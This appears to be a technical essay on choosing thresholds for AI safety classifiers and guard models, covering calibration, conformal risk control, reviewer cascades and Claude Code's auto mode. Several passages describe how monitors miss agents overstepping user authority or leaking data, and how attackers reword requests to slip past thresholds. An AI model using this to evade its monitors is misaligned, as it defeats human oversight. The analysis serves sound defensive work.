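Temperature scaling can change a classifier's decisions at any fixed threshold other than 0.5. Hu writes that it changes confidence "but not the decisions", which is true at a threshold of 0.5 because a score of 0.5 stays at 0.5 and no score crosses it. For example, a raw score of 0.982 has log-odds of 4. At a temperature of 4, the log-odds become 1 and the score becomes 0.731, so an item that was flagged at a threshold of 0.9 is no longer flagged.

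| Raw score | Score at temperature 4 | Threshold of 0.2 | Threshold of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.274 | Allowed before, flagged after | Allowed both times |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Flagged both times | Allowed both times |
| 0.982 | 0.731 | Flagged both times | Flagged before, allowed after |
| 0.9999 | 0.909 | Flagged both times | Flagged both times |

Whether the operator should change the threshold after temperature scaling depends on how they chose it. If they derived 0.2 from how harmful each kind of error is, the threshold should stay at 0.2, because the correction is meant to change the decisions. But if they chose 0.9 because it kept the false positive rate of the raw scores below 1%, they must change it to 0.634 at a temperature of 4 to keep flagging the same items. Temperature scaling never changes the order of items, so it can't improve the AUROC or the recall available at a given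 false positive rate.

A single temperature can't correct a model that leans towards one answer. Llama-3.1-8B flags 85% of harmless items at a threshold of 0.5 both before and after temperature scaling, and its ECE after scaling is 11.8%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains that Platt scaling also adds a constant to the log-odds, which can move scores across 0.5. Contextual calibration estimates a model's bias towards one answer from an input with no meaningful content, then removes that bias. Liu and colleagues found that contextual calibration worked well for prompts, even without labelled examples, while temperature scaling worked better for responses.

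Corrections can also fail on new data. *ufakzeka-karar* (2026), which describes a Turkish decision model, reports that a temperature fitted on one set of questions raised a smoothed version of the ECE from 2.7% to 4.5% on another. The model had been slightly overconfident on the first set, and the correction probably went too far on the second. Hu's test avoids this problem because both halves come from the same seven benchmarks. But half of those items are harmful, so the corrected scores would still overstate risk in traffic where harmful items are rare.

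### Reasoning can make the highest scores less useful

Some recent guard models write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Chegini and colleagues tested whether this helps when false alarms must be rare. They trained a version of Llama-3-8B to classify prompts and responses, and ran it with and without reasoning on nine safety test sets.

| | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
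| Accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 | 80.6% | 76.9% |
| Recall at a 1% false positive rate | 13.8% | 40.0% |

Reasoning made the model more accurate but reduced its recall at the strict threshold by almost two-thirds. In the running example of 10,000 requests, 360 of them harmful, the model would catch about 50 harmful requests with reasoning and 144 without.

Accuracy did not show the loss because it measures a different point on the ROC curve. At a threshold of 0.5, the reasoning model flagged 15.3% of harmless items, or 153 out of every 1,000. A 1% cap allows only 10, so the threshold has to rise above the scores of the other 143. Reasoning pushed most scores close to 0 or 1, including those of the mistakes, so a threshold high enough to exclude the false alarms also excluded most of the correct flags. Accuracy counts a mistake with a score of 0.51 the same as one with a score of 0.999.

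Chegini and colleagues traced how this happens by stopping the model after each word of its reasoning and reading the score. One harmless prompt asked for a short video script about making money with AI tools. The score rose from 9% to 99% as the model wrote that the topic might attract people vulnerable to scams. The average score of other false alarms rose in a similar way. Reasoning a second time may not expose such mistakes. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026), a different guard changed only 2.5% of its verdicts on text when it generated new reasoning.

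Mistakes in the test labels may account for some of the low recall. If 1% of the items labelled harmless are harmful, a good classifier will give them high scores, and they will count as false alarms and use up the whole allowance. But the tests with and without reasoning used the same labels, and the pattern held across several model families, so label errors are unlikely to explain the whole difference.

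Reasoning can also improve the average calibration of a model while weakening it at strict thresholds. In Hu's tests, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to reason had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 10.9%, compared with 36.8% for the ordinary version. The ordinary version was wrong so often that higher accuracy alone would have reduced its ECE.

Temperature scaling can't repair the loss of recall, because the false alarms would still rank above many harmful items. Averaging the scores from both modes is more promising. In tests on hallucination detection (spotting answers that a source document doesn't support), averaging gave QwQ-32B a recall of 58.0% at the 1% cap, compared with 51.8% without reasoning and 39.2% with it. On one safety test set, telling the model to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain raised the reasoning mode's recall from 21.5% to 40.1%. The gap between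 the two modes narrows at caps of 3% and 5%, so an operator who can tolerate more false alarms has less reason to avoid the reasoning mode.

### When the score measures severity

FlexGuard's severity score is based on a scoring guide, not on how often items turn out to be harmful. To create training examples, Ding and colleagues had a language model score items using the guide, which has five levels of severity. It sets a starting score for each level and adds points for features such as clear intent or detailed instructions. They then adjusted the scores to fall between 0 and 40 for items labelled safe and between 40 and 100 for items labelled unsafe, and trained FlexGuard to reproduce the adjusted scores.

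Their benchmark, FlexBench, tests whether a classifier can follow policies of different strictness. It contains 2,000 prompts and 2,000 responses. Half are benign, and the rest are divided equally among low, moderate, high and extreme severity. The strict policy allows only benign items, the moderate policy also allows low severity, and the loose policy allows moderate severity as well. The table gives F1 scores, with a separate threshold or severity cut-off for each policy. GPT-5 received the policy in its prompt instead.

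| | Prompts: strict | Moderate | Loose | Responses: strict | Moderate | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 83.0 | 75.2 | 67.1 | 69.2 | 81.2 | 79.5 |
| WildGuard | 78.8 | 74.4 | 59.2 | 66.7 | 54.6 | 74.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66.7 | 54.0 | 56.6 | 66.7 | 70.5 | 69.7 |
| BingoGuard | 81.8 | 72.5 | 68.3 | 74.8 | 78.4 | 76.6 |
| GPT-5 | 71.0 | 77.6 | 71.3 | 74.1 | 81.3 | 76.9 |
| FlexGuard | 84.0 | 83.1 | 78.3 | 75.8 | 82.7 | 82.4 |
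| Flagging everything | 66.7 | 54.5 | 40.0 | 66.7 | 54.5 | 40.0 |

On prompts, Qwen3Guard dropped 16 points between the strict and the loose policy, WildGuard almost 20 and FlexGuard about 6. The falling share of unsafe items explains part of these drops, but it can't explain the results on responses. Qwen3Guard's worst result on responses came under the strict policy, where unsafe items are most common. It evidently did poorly at distinguishing mildly harmful responses from benign ones.

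The last row, which follows from the share of unsafe items, shows that some of the tuned thresholds were useless. Llama Guard 3's scores under the strict policy and two of WildGuard's scores on responses are exactly what a system would get by flagging everything. Under the moderate policy, WildGuard's F1 on responses was 77.5 with its ordinary yes-or-no answers but only 54.6 after tuning, so the comparison makes WildGuard look less adaptable than it is. FlexGuard also had the advantage of learning from the same kind of scoring guide used to draft the test labels, although human annotators then corrected those labels.

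Even if FlexGuard ranks severity well, the cost rule doesn't apply directly to its scores. An operator who considers one miss as bad as four false alarms needs a threshold at a 20% probability of harm, but a FlexGuard score of 20 marks the boundary between benign and low-severity content. The score can also hide uncertainty. Suppose there is a 70% chance that an item's correct score is 10 and a 30% chance that it is 90. FlexGuard's training reward for the score falls in proportion to the size of the error, so a score of 10 earns the highest expected reward, even though it doesn't show the 30% chance of extreme content.

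To use the cost rule, the operator would need labelled examples showing what share of items at each FlexGuard score break the policy. That share would differ between policies, since an item of moderate severity violates the strict policy but not the loose one. Severity would still matter for estimating how much harm a miss does, which the rule also takes into account.

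## Will a threshold chosen on test data hold in use?

Test sets for safety classifiers are often about half harmful, while perhaps one request in 1,000 is harmful in real traffic. As a result, a threshold that performs well on the test set can produce mostly false flags in use, even if the classifier's recall and false positive rate stay the same.

### Rare harm makes most flags wrong

Take a classifier with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%.

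| | Balanced test | In use, one in 1,000 harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 2,000 | 100,000 |
| Harmful items | 1,000 | 100 |
| Harmful items flagged | 900 | 90 |
| Harmless items flagged | 10 | 999 |
| Precision | 98.9% | 8.3% |

One flag in 91 is a mistake in the test, but in use there are eleven mistaken flags for every correct one. The effect is less extreme in the running example, where a fall in prevalence from 3.6% to 1.8% would lower precision at a threshold of 0.3 from 52.5% to 35%.

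Scores need correcting for the same reason. The odds of a probability *p* are *p* / (1 − *p*), and the correction multiplies the odds of the score by the change in the odds of harm:

corrected odds = odds of the score × [π_use / (1 − π_use)] / [π_test / (1 − π_test)]

Here π_test is the prevalence of harm in the data used to calibrate the scores, and π_use is its prevalence in real traffic. If the calibration data were balanced, the test odds of harm are 1. If 1% of real traffic is harmful, the odds in use are 1/99. A score of 0.8, which has odds of 4, then has corrected odds of 4/99, a probability of about 3.9%.

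An operator can correct the threshold instead of the scores. If a miss is as bad as four false alarms, the threshold on corrected scores should be 0.2, which at a prevalence of 1% corresponds to an uncorrected score of 0.96. An operator who applied 0.2 to the uncorrected scores would flag items with as little as a 0.25% chance of being harmful, in effect treating a miss as 396 times as bad as a false alarm.

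The correction assumes that only the proportions of harmful and harmless requests change, and that each kind resembles its counterpart in the test data. This is often doubtful. If many of the harmless test items look dangerous, ordinary harmless requests will score 0.8 less often than those items do, and the 3.9% estimate will be too low. If real attackers disguise their requests better than the test's writers did, the estimate may be too high. Labelling a few hundred real requests that score near the threshold is a more direct check than the formula.

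### How many test items are enough?

Even if the test items perfectly resemble real traffic, a small test can't establish a low error rate. If the true false positive rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no false alarms in *n* harmless items is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. A test with no false alarms therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 harmless items if none causes a false alarm, and more than 4,700 if one does.

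A good classifier can easily fail such a test. If its true false-alarm rate is 0.05%, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of producing no false alarms on 3,000 items. The calculation also assumes that the items are independent. A test set made of 30 variations on each of 100 templates has 3,000 items but may contain little more information than 100 independent items.

Recall is usually known less precisely than the false positive rate, because real harmful examples are much scarcer than harmless ones. Anthropic's tests of auto mode, for example, included only 52 real cases of an agent going beyond what its user had authorised, and the classifier missed nine of them. The miss rate is 17%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. Narrowing it to about five percentage points either side would take about 220 cases. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a team would have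 to label about 220,000 random requests to find that many.

Reviewing only flagged requests doesn't reveal the classifier's misses, which are all among the unflagged requests. Invented examples are easier to get, but they measure recall only on the kinds of requests the team thought of.

### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

Conformal risk control builds the uncertainty from a limited sample into the choice of threshold. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* applies it to classifiers that watch a language model's responses. Suppose an operator wants a false positive rate of at most 1% and has 1,000 harmless items that played no part in training. The method has three steps:

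1. Score all 1,000 items.
2. For each possible threshold, count the false alarms, add 1, and divide by 1,001.
3. Choose the lowest threshold for which the result is at most 1%.

The rule allows nine false alarms, since 10/1,001 is just under 1%. If the next harmless request is equally likely to land at any rank when scored alongside the 1,000 test items, its chance of being among the ten highest scores is 10/1,001. The system flags it only if it is among those ten. This argument uses only the ranking, so the scores need not be calibrated. Researchers call the 1,000 items a "calibration set", but the method does not change the scores.

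The same rule can limit misses. *CORA* (2026) uses it to choose a threshold that caps the expected rate of harmful actions by an agent that operates a phone. The added 1 covers the worst case, in which the next action is harmful and is not blocked. With only 52 harmful examples, the rule could not guarantee a miss rate below 1/53, or 1.9%, even if the classifier caught all of them.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the guarantee holds only on average, over both the next item and the choice of test items. Different sets of 1,000 harmless items would give different thresholds. If each threshold allows nine false alarms in its set, about 46% of the thresholds have a true false positive rate above 1%, but the others have rates low enough to keep the average below 1%.

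*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* also describes a stricter rule, which calculates an upper confidence bound on the false positive rate at each threshold and requires the bound to be below the cap. An exact 95% confidence bound allows four false alarms instead of nine.

Learn then Test, from the paper of that name, *Learn then Test* (2021), gives a similar promise for a wider range of problems. It treats each threshold as a hypothesis to test:

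1. List the candidate thresholds before looking at the held-out data.
2. For each one, adopt the hypothesis that its true error rate is above the cap.
3. Compute a p-value, the chance of seeing so few errors if that hypothesis were true.
4. Keep the thresholds whose p-values are low enough after a correction for testing several at once.
5. From those, choose the threshold that does best on another measure, such as recall.

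The simplest correction divides the permitted chance of error, here 5%, by the number of candidate thresholds. The running example has four, so each p-value must be at most 1.25%, which allows three false alarms in 1,000.

| Rule for a 1% cap, with 1,000 harmless items | False alarms allowed | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Take the test result at face value | 10 | Nothing |
| Conformal risk control | 9 | The rate is at most 1% on average |
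| Upper confidence bound | 4 | The rate is at most 1% with 95% confidence |
| Learn then Test, four candidates | 3 | The same, for whichever surviving candidate the operator picks |

The stricter guarantees lower recall. In the running example, a threshold of 0.6 has an actual false positive rate of 0.52%, well within the cap, but Learn then Test would accept it only about a quarter of the time. The rest of the time, the operator would usually have to fall back on 0.9, which would reduce recall from 41.7% to 25%. With 5,000 harmless test items, the method would accept 0.6 more than 90% of the time.

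The formula for the p-value also matters a great deal when the cap is low. *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (2022) gives a common one, the Hoeffding formula:

p-value = exp(−2*n*(α − observed rate)²)

where α is the cap. For a cap of 1% and a perfect result on 1,000 items, this gives 0.82, which is no evidence at all. Reaching 0.05 would take about 15,000 items without a false alarm, compared with 299 for an exact calculation. The paper also mentions a tighter formula, and a team with a low cap should use that or the exact binomial one.

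### When Learn then Test is necessary

Conformal risk control requires an error measure that moves in only one direction as the threshold rises. The false positive rate meets this requirement because raising the threshold can never add a false positive. Precision can rise or fall, depending on how many of the flags removed by the higher threshold were correct, so it does not meet the requirement.

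The operator chooses the threshold using the held-out items, so it fits them better than it fits the next item. A guarantee can allow for this when the error measure moves in only one direction as the threshold rises, but it can fail when the measure doesn't. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) constructs a case in which the measure rises and falls repeatedly and a published guarantee fails, although the data meet its stated assumptions. The excess error is only about 0.002, so the example matters more for the proof than for everyday practice.

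Learn then Test has no such condition and can handle several thresholds at once. *CARE* (2026), a safety layer for medical summaries, uses conformal risk control for invented content, where it has one threshold to set, and Learn then Test for omissions, where it has two settings.

*Risk Control for LLM as a Judge with Abstention*, a worked example from the Python library MAPIE, uses simulated scores for a language model that judges whether answers are hallucinated. The target is a precision of at least 80% for "hallucinated" verdicts. Thresholds chosen only by their results on the held-out data had a precision of 82.8% on that data and 80.6% on new data, just above the target. The thresholds with a guarantee had a precision of 89.6% on the held-out data and 87.3% on new data, but left 8% of answers without a verdict.

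### The assumption that users break

All these guarantees assume that the held-out items and the next one are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The next request must therefore come from the same mix of people, topics and intentions as the held-out items. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* found that false alarms stayed within their limits for conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful answers. But its held-out and test conversations came from the same collection, so the experiment did not test what happens when users change. The limit on false alarms also did not ensure good recall. With Llama Guard's scores, the monitors caught fewer than 80% of the unsafe conversations.

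Users' behavior changes partly in response to the threshold. Someone whose request is refused will often reword it and try again, and an attacker will keep using wording that gets past the classifier. Live traffic then contains more requests that score close to the threshold than the test set did.

*Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) measured a similar feedback effect in a robot controller that made new plans more often when its uncertainty was high. Uncertainty was meant to exceed the threshold 10% of the time. It did so 15.6% of the time on ordinary runs, which followed a fixed schedule, and 33.3% of the time when the controller set its own schedule. The last rate was higher because the controller's responses to high uncertainty led to more states in which uncertainty was high, even though nobody was trying to defeat it.

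Adaptation weakens a guarantee on recall more than one on the false positive rate, because people who want to get past the classifier choose their requests to do so, while most people with harmless requests never think about it. A company can reasonably guarantee a false positive rate from a sample of its traffic, but it should treat any recall figure as a measurement of the attacks it has tried.

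*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) studied guards on language models' tool calls, such as sending a message or changing a file. When the researchers applied thresholds to tools they had not used for calibration, a single fixed threshold stayed within its error budget in 14 of 24 conditions. A single threshold set by conformal risk control, whose guarantee did not cover the new tools, stayed within budget in 12. Fixed thresholds set separately for different roles within a tool call did best, staying within budget in 19.

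### Does the guarantee improve the decisions?

A guarantee helps to choose a point on the ROC curve but does not change the curve. *Class-Conditional Conformal Triage for ICAO Face-Image Compliance under Class Imbalance* (Yildirim and Skarga-Bandurova, 2026) compared several conformal methods with ordinary thresholds for checking passport photographs. It plotted recall against the false positive rate and found that a calibrated classifier, with its threshold tried at every setting, "matches or weakly dominates the conformal methods". Part of the gap arose because the comparison counted a conformal method's request for a new photograph as a missed violation.

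The conformal methods had a different advantage. One of them, applied separately to violations, included the correct answer among its plausible labels for about 90% of violations, as intended. The ordinary thresholds had no guarantee for violations. The photographs were synthetic and each broke exactly one of the rules tested, so these differences may be larger or smaller for text or agents' actions. The general point still applies, because for a yes-or-no question these methods are ways of setting thresholds.

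In the same study, a method with one guarantee for all photographs included the correct answer about 90% of the time overall, but only 37% of the time for violations of one rule. Most photographs complied with that rule, and good results on those hid the failures. This problem is extreme for safety classifiers. In the running example, a system that flags nothing would satisfy a guarantee of at most 5% errors. An operator should therefore ask for separate limits on false alarms and misses.

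A threshold can also limit how often a system interferes with a response as the language model writes it. Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, train a classifier to estimate, after each token, the probability that the finished response will be safe. The filter rejects any token that would take this probability below a threshold *c*, and the language model draws another. An intervention is unnecessary if the original response would have turned out safe. For exact probabilities, they prove that

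share of safe responses changed ≤ [*c* / (1 − *c*)] × average of [(1 − *p*) / *p*]

where *p* is the probability of a safe response at the start, and the average is over the safe responses. If *p* is 0.9 for every prompt and *c* is 0.3, the limit is 0.43 × 0.11, or 4.8%.

For the probability that a response is safe to fall from 0.9 to 0.3, the odds that it is unsafe must grow from 1/9 to 7/3, a factor of 21. Among responses that end up safe, those odds behave like a player's money in a fair game, which doesn't rise on average. The player has at most a 1 in 21 chance of ever multiplying the stake by 21, which is again 4.8%.

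Real classifiers only estimate the probability, so the proof no longer applies. Einbinder and colleagues therefore record the lowest estimate in each of several hundred safe responses and use conformal risk control to set *c*. In their tests, the rate of unnecessary interventions stayed close to the chosen target. The method also balanced safety and helpfulness better than the alternatives on two of three datasets, but not on the third. Another language model labeled the responses for safety, so the limit on unnecessary interventions covers responses that model labeled safe. The limit holds only for prompts like those in the held-out set.

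### Drift and updates

Traffic also changes without any attack, such as when a news event brings new topics or a product gains users in another country. In experiments on language model outputs, *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) found that fixed thresholds exceeded their risk limits in 60% to 88% of cases after such a shift in the data. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) offers one remedy, a version of conformal risk control for data that are not exchangeable.

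Another remedy is to adjust the threshold continuously. For a cap α on the false positive rate, the operator could update it after each harmless item:

new threshold = old threshold + γ × (*f* − α)

where *f* is 1 if the system flagged the item and 0 if it didn't, and γ sets the size of the steps. With α at 1% and γ at 0.01, each false alarm raises the threshold by 0.0099 and each correct pass lowers it by 0.0001. The two balance when the system flags one harmless item in 100. This keeps the long-run average near the cap, but the rate can be far from it for a while. An attacker could also exploit the rule, by submitting harmless requests that look dangerous until the threshold rises.

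Such updates need labels, which are much easier to get for false alarms than for misses. When harm is rare, nearly all requests are harmless, so reviewers can estimate the false positive rate by checking only the flagged requests and dividing the number of mistaken flags by the total number of requests. To track recall, they would also have to search the unflagged requests for misses.

You can measure the flag rate without labels, but you can't tell from it alone why it changed. For the classifier with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate, the flag rate rises from 1.09% to 1.18% if prevalence doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%. It also rises to 1.18% if prevalence stays at 0.1% and the false positive rate increases to 1.09%. The increase in prevalence calls for more reviewers or an investigation, and the increase in the false positive rate calls for a higher threshold.

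What the operator must measure again depends on what changed.

| Change | What can no longer be relied on | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Harm becomes more or less common | Precision and calibration | Estimate prevalence again and correct the scores |
| Harmless users or topics change | False positive rate, precision and calibration | Review a new sample of flags |
| Attackers find new methods | Recall | Test on the new attacks |
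| The company updates the classifier or its prompt | All of the measurements | Choose the threshold again |
| The company updates the language model | All measurements on its responses or actions | Collect and label new outputs |
| The policy changes | The test labels | Relabel the test items, then repeat every measurement |

A classifier update is easy to mishandle because the old threshold will still run on the new scores. If the new version gives less extreme scores, a threshold of 0.9 might flag half as many requests, and no error message would appear. It is safer to run both versions on the same traffic, find the threshold that gives the new version the same false positive rate as the old one, and then compare their recall.

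Updating the language model can affect whether a threshold holds, even if the classifier stays the same. In Liu and colleagues' audit, one guard's calibration error was several times higher on one model's responses than on another's, which suggests that the effect can be large. The risk is especially high for value-filtered decoding, because its classifier takes the language model's internal state as input.

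Teams should also replace the held-out items from time to time. If a team tries 20 versions of a classifier on the same 1,000 items and releases the best, some of its apparent quality will be luck. Learn then Test can correct for this if the team counts every combination of version and threshold as a candidate. Twenty versions with four thresholds each make 80 candidates, and the simple correction would then allow only one false alarm in 1,000 instead of three.

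## What changes when a flag can lead to review, a retry or a warning?

The threshold of 0.2 in the running example applies to a system that refuses every request it flags. A milder response does less harm to someone whose request was harmless, so it usually justifies a lower threshold.

### How the response changes the threshold

Suppose a response to a flag does harm *c* to the user when the request is harmless, and prevents harm *b* when the request is harmful. Under the cost rule, responding is better than doing nothing when the score is at least *c* / (*c* + *b*). The values below are invented, on a scale where a mistaken refusal counts as 1 and a miss counts as 4.

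| Response to a flag | Cost to a harmless user | Harm prevented if the request is harmful | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend the account | 40 | 10 | 0.80 |
| Refuse the request | 1 | 4 | 0.20 |
| Make an agent try another way | 0.1 | 4 | 0.024 |
| Warn, and half of the harmful users stop | 0.1 | 2 | 0.048 |
| Warn, and one in 20 stops | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.33 |

Suspension prevents more harm than a refusal because it also stops later requests, but it needs a much higher threshold because it hurts an innocent user so much. The same is true of a referral to the police. The last row is an exception to the rule that milder responses justify lower thresholds. A warning that hardly anyone heeds is milder than a refusal, but it prevents so little harm that it isn't worth bothering people with at low scores.

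If the operator in the running example replaced refusals with retries, it should lower the threshold from 0.3 to 0.1. False alarms would rise from 190 to 730, but each would do a tenth of the harm, so their total harm would fall from 190 to 73. Misses would fall from 150 to 90.

The best classifier can also depend on what a flag does. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) compares two models that decide which permissions an agent should have for a task. In 21% of tasks, RoBERTa-large, a small text classifier, withheld a permission the task needed. The language model Claude Haiku did so in 11%. If the system enforces these denials, the tasks fail. RoBERTa-large could offer lower risk than Haiku for the same availability, but only when the system handled up to 84% of tasks automatically. An operator who needed to automate more tasks than that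 had to use Haiku and accept the extra risk.

### Two thresholds and a reviewer

An operator with human reviewers can use two thresholds. The system allows requests that score below the lower one, blocks those that score at or above the upper one, and sends the rest to a reviewer.

Suppose a mistaken refusal has a loss of 1, wrongly allowing a request has a loss of 4, and a review has a loss of 0.2, including the delay to the user. Suppose also that reviewers are always right. For a request with a calibrated score of *p*, the expected loss is 4*p* for allowing it, 0.2 for reviewing it, and 1 − *p* for blocking it. Review therefore has the lowest expected loss when *p* is between 0.05 and 0.8.

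| Risk score | Requests | Cheapest response | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9,000 | Allow | 360 |
| 0.10 | 600 | Review | 120 |
| 0.30 | 200 | Review | 40 |
| 0.60 | 100 | Review | 20 |
| 0.90 | 100 | Block | 10 |
| All | 10,000 | | 550 |

The best single threshold had a total cost of 790. The saving requires 900 reviews, and it shrinks if reviewers make mistakes. If they missed one harmful request in five, the range of scores worth reviewing would narrow to about 0.06 to 0.44. The system should then automatically block the requests that score 0.60, which would bring the total cost to 666.

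*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes a similar arrangement at Nuro, a self-driving technology company. Before auto mode existed, an engineer there built a tool that sent each action a coding agent proposed to a small model. The tool approved routine actions, about 90% of the total, and sent sensitive ones to a person over Slack. Nuro's engineers now use auto mode, but they also set rules that deny the most dangerous commands outright.

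### Which items should a person see?

A classifier abstains when it leaves uncertain items for someone else to decide. Hu tested abstention on Safety-Flag by removing the least confident half of each model's answers and measuring the error rate on the rest. The last column below is calculated from the two error rates.

| Model | Error rate on all items | Error rate on the more confident half | Share of errors sent to people |
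|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13.6% | 4.4% | 84% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.3% | 8.4% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.5% | 8.4% | 80% |
| Mistral-7B | 25.5% | 12.0% | 76% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32.2% | 24.7% | 62% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.4% | 33.2% | 64% |

Sending a random half of the items to people would catch half of the errors, and choosing that half by confidence catches more with every model. Hu measures the benefit in percentage points, which favours models that make many errors to begin with. Llama-3.1-8B gains more by this measure than Qwen2.5-32B (13.2 points against 9.2), but it still gets about a third of the items it decides alone wrong.

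Few companies could review half their traffic, but sending people only the fifth of items with the lowest confidence would catch 57% of Qwen2.5-32B's errors. The benefit also held within individual benchmarks, so it did not come only from sending people the hardest benchmarks.

Ranking by confidence suits an operator who considers both kinds of error equally bad. In the running example, the classifier is least certain about requests that score 0.60, where the more likely answer is wrong 40% of the time. But if a miss is as bad as four false alarms, reviewers should start with the requests that score 0.30, because the system would otherwise refuse them all and 70% of those refusals would be mistakes.

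Abstention cannot help with errors that look certain, such as the 90 harmful requests among the 9,000 that score 0.01 in the running example.

### Letting a bigger model decide

A second model can replace the human reviewer. In a cascade, a small classifier decides the cases where its confidence is high and passes the rest to a larger one. *Calibrated Deferral Routing for Cost-Efficient Guardrails*, a 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning paper, tested cascades with 18 guard models on ten benchmarks. A cascade from a 2-billion-parameter model to an 8-billion-parameter one came within one percentage point of the larger model's accuracy and cost 55% less to run. If running costs are proportional to model size, the larger model processed only about a fifth of the inputs.

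The guards had expected calibration errors of 6% to 28% before correction, and mostly below 2.5% after it. Correction matters because an overconfident small model will keep items that it should defer. An operator needs calibrated scores to defer every item with more than a 5% chance of error, but only a good ranking to defer the least certain 20% of items.

A drop of one percentage point in accuracy means ten more errors per 1,000 items, whether they are misses or false alarms.

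### How Claude Code's auto mode works

Claude Code's auto mode is a cascade that defers in one direction only. It automatically allows tools that only read or search, and edits to files inside the user's project, which the user can inspect and reverse with version control. All other actions go to the classifier.

The first stage leans towards blocking. If it allows an action, the action runs. If it flags an action, a second stage reads the same input, reasons about it in writing and makes the final decision. The second stage can therefore remove false alarms but can't catch anything the first stage missed.

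Anthropic tested the system on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, 52 real cases of an agent overstepping its authority, and 1,000 invented attempts to send private data elsewhere.

| | False positive rate, real traffic | Miss rate, real overstepping | Miss rate, invented data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage clears about 95% of the first stage's false alarms, reducing their rate from 8.5% to 0.4%. It also loses about one in nine of the dangerous actions that the first stage caught, which lowers recall on real overstepping from 93.4% to 83%. The recall figures are rough, and the first stage's figure is probably an average over several runs, because its miss rate does not correspond to a whole number of the 52 cases.

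Whether the second stage is worthwhile depends on how common dangerous actions are. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, the second stage prevents about 810 mistaken blocks per 10,000 actions and lets through about one more dangerous action. At that rate, it is worthwhile only if missing a dangerous action is less than about 780 times as bad as a mistaken block.

Anthropic's figures don't show whether reasoning is better than a stricter first stage. To find out, the company would have to raise the first stage's threshold until its false positive rate was also 0.4%, then compare recall. The result is hard to predict, because Chegini and colleagues found that their guard model had much lower recall at a 1% false positive rate with reasoning than without it.

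In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not clearly agreed to overwriting the project's history. Anthropic tried changing the classifier's prompt to fix this, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

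### Why a mistaken block costs an agent little

Claude Code returns each denial to the agent with the reason and an instruction to find a safer way, so a false alarm usually leads to only one retry. A person who gets a mistaken refusal from a chatbot has to reword the request or give up.

Mistaken blocks do more harm as they accumulate, which counts against blocking everything the first stage flags, even though a lost production database could easily be worse than 780 short delays. Claude Code stops and asks the user after three denials in a row or 20 in a session. With a false positive rate of 8.5%, an agent doing only harmless work would reach 20 denials after about 235 checked actions on average. At 0.4%, it would take about 5,000. When the agent runs without a user present, reaching either limit ends the process, so each false alarm puts more work at risk.

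Other parts of auto mode respond more mildly or more strictly. A separate classifier scans the web pages, files and tool results that the agent reads. If it detects possible hidden instructions, it adds a warning but leaves the text in place. Another check reviews the work of a subagent, a second agent to which the first has delegated a task, and also only adds a warning. In contrast, auto mode is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside party. A user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

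The number of denials in ordinary use is hard to interpret. Vorwerck reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included a denial and calls this "evidence the classifier is doing real work". But with a false positive rate of 0.4%, a session in which the classifier checks 26 harmless actions has a 10% chance of at least one mistaken denial. Gusto would need to review the denials to know how many had prevented harm.

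### Are people better at catching dangerous commands?

Auto mode replaces a person who approves each action, so its errors should be compared with that person's. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. It commissioned a study in which 1,053 paid testers did coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not what it measured.

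The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%). The published figures also show how much their decisions overlapped.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers approved 110 of the 116 commands that the classifier let through, so asking them as well would have caught only six more. Reviewers this unreliable would not be worth consulting in the running example. If they caught 13.6% of harmful requests and each review counted as 0.2 of a mistaken refusal, then at every score either allowing or blocking would have a lower expected loss than review.

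People may review prompts better when they see fewer of them. The testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission prompts. Rejecting a plan may only express a preference, but the higher rate suggests that people give plans more thought.

The study has several weaknesses. Anthropic, which sells the product, designed it and published the results. The testers had no code of their own to lose, which may have made them less careful. The commands were clearly dangerous, so the 89% is weak evidence about cases where the right answer is uncertain. The study also gives no false alarm rate for the testers or for auto mode, which matters because a system that blocked every command would have caught 100% of the dangerous ones.

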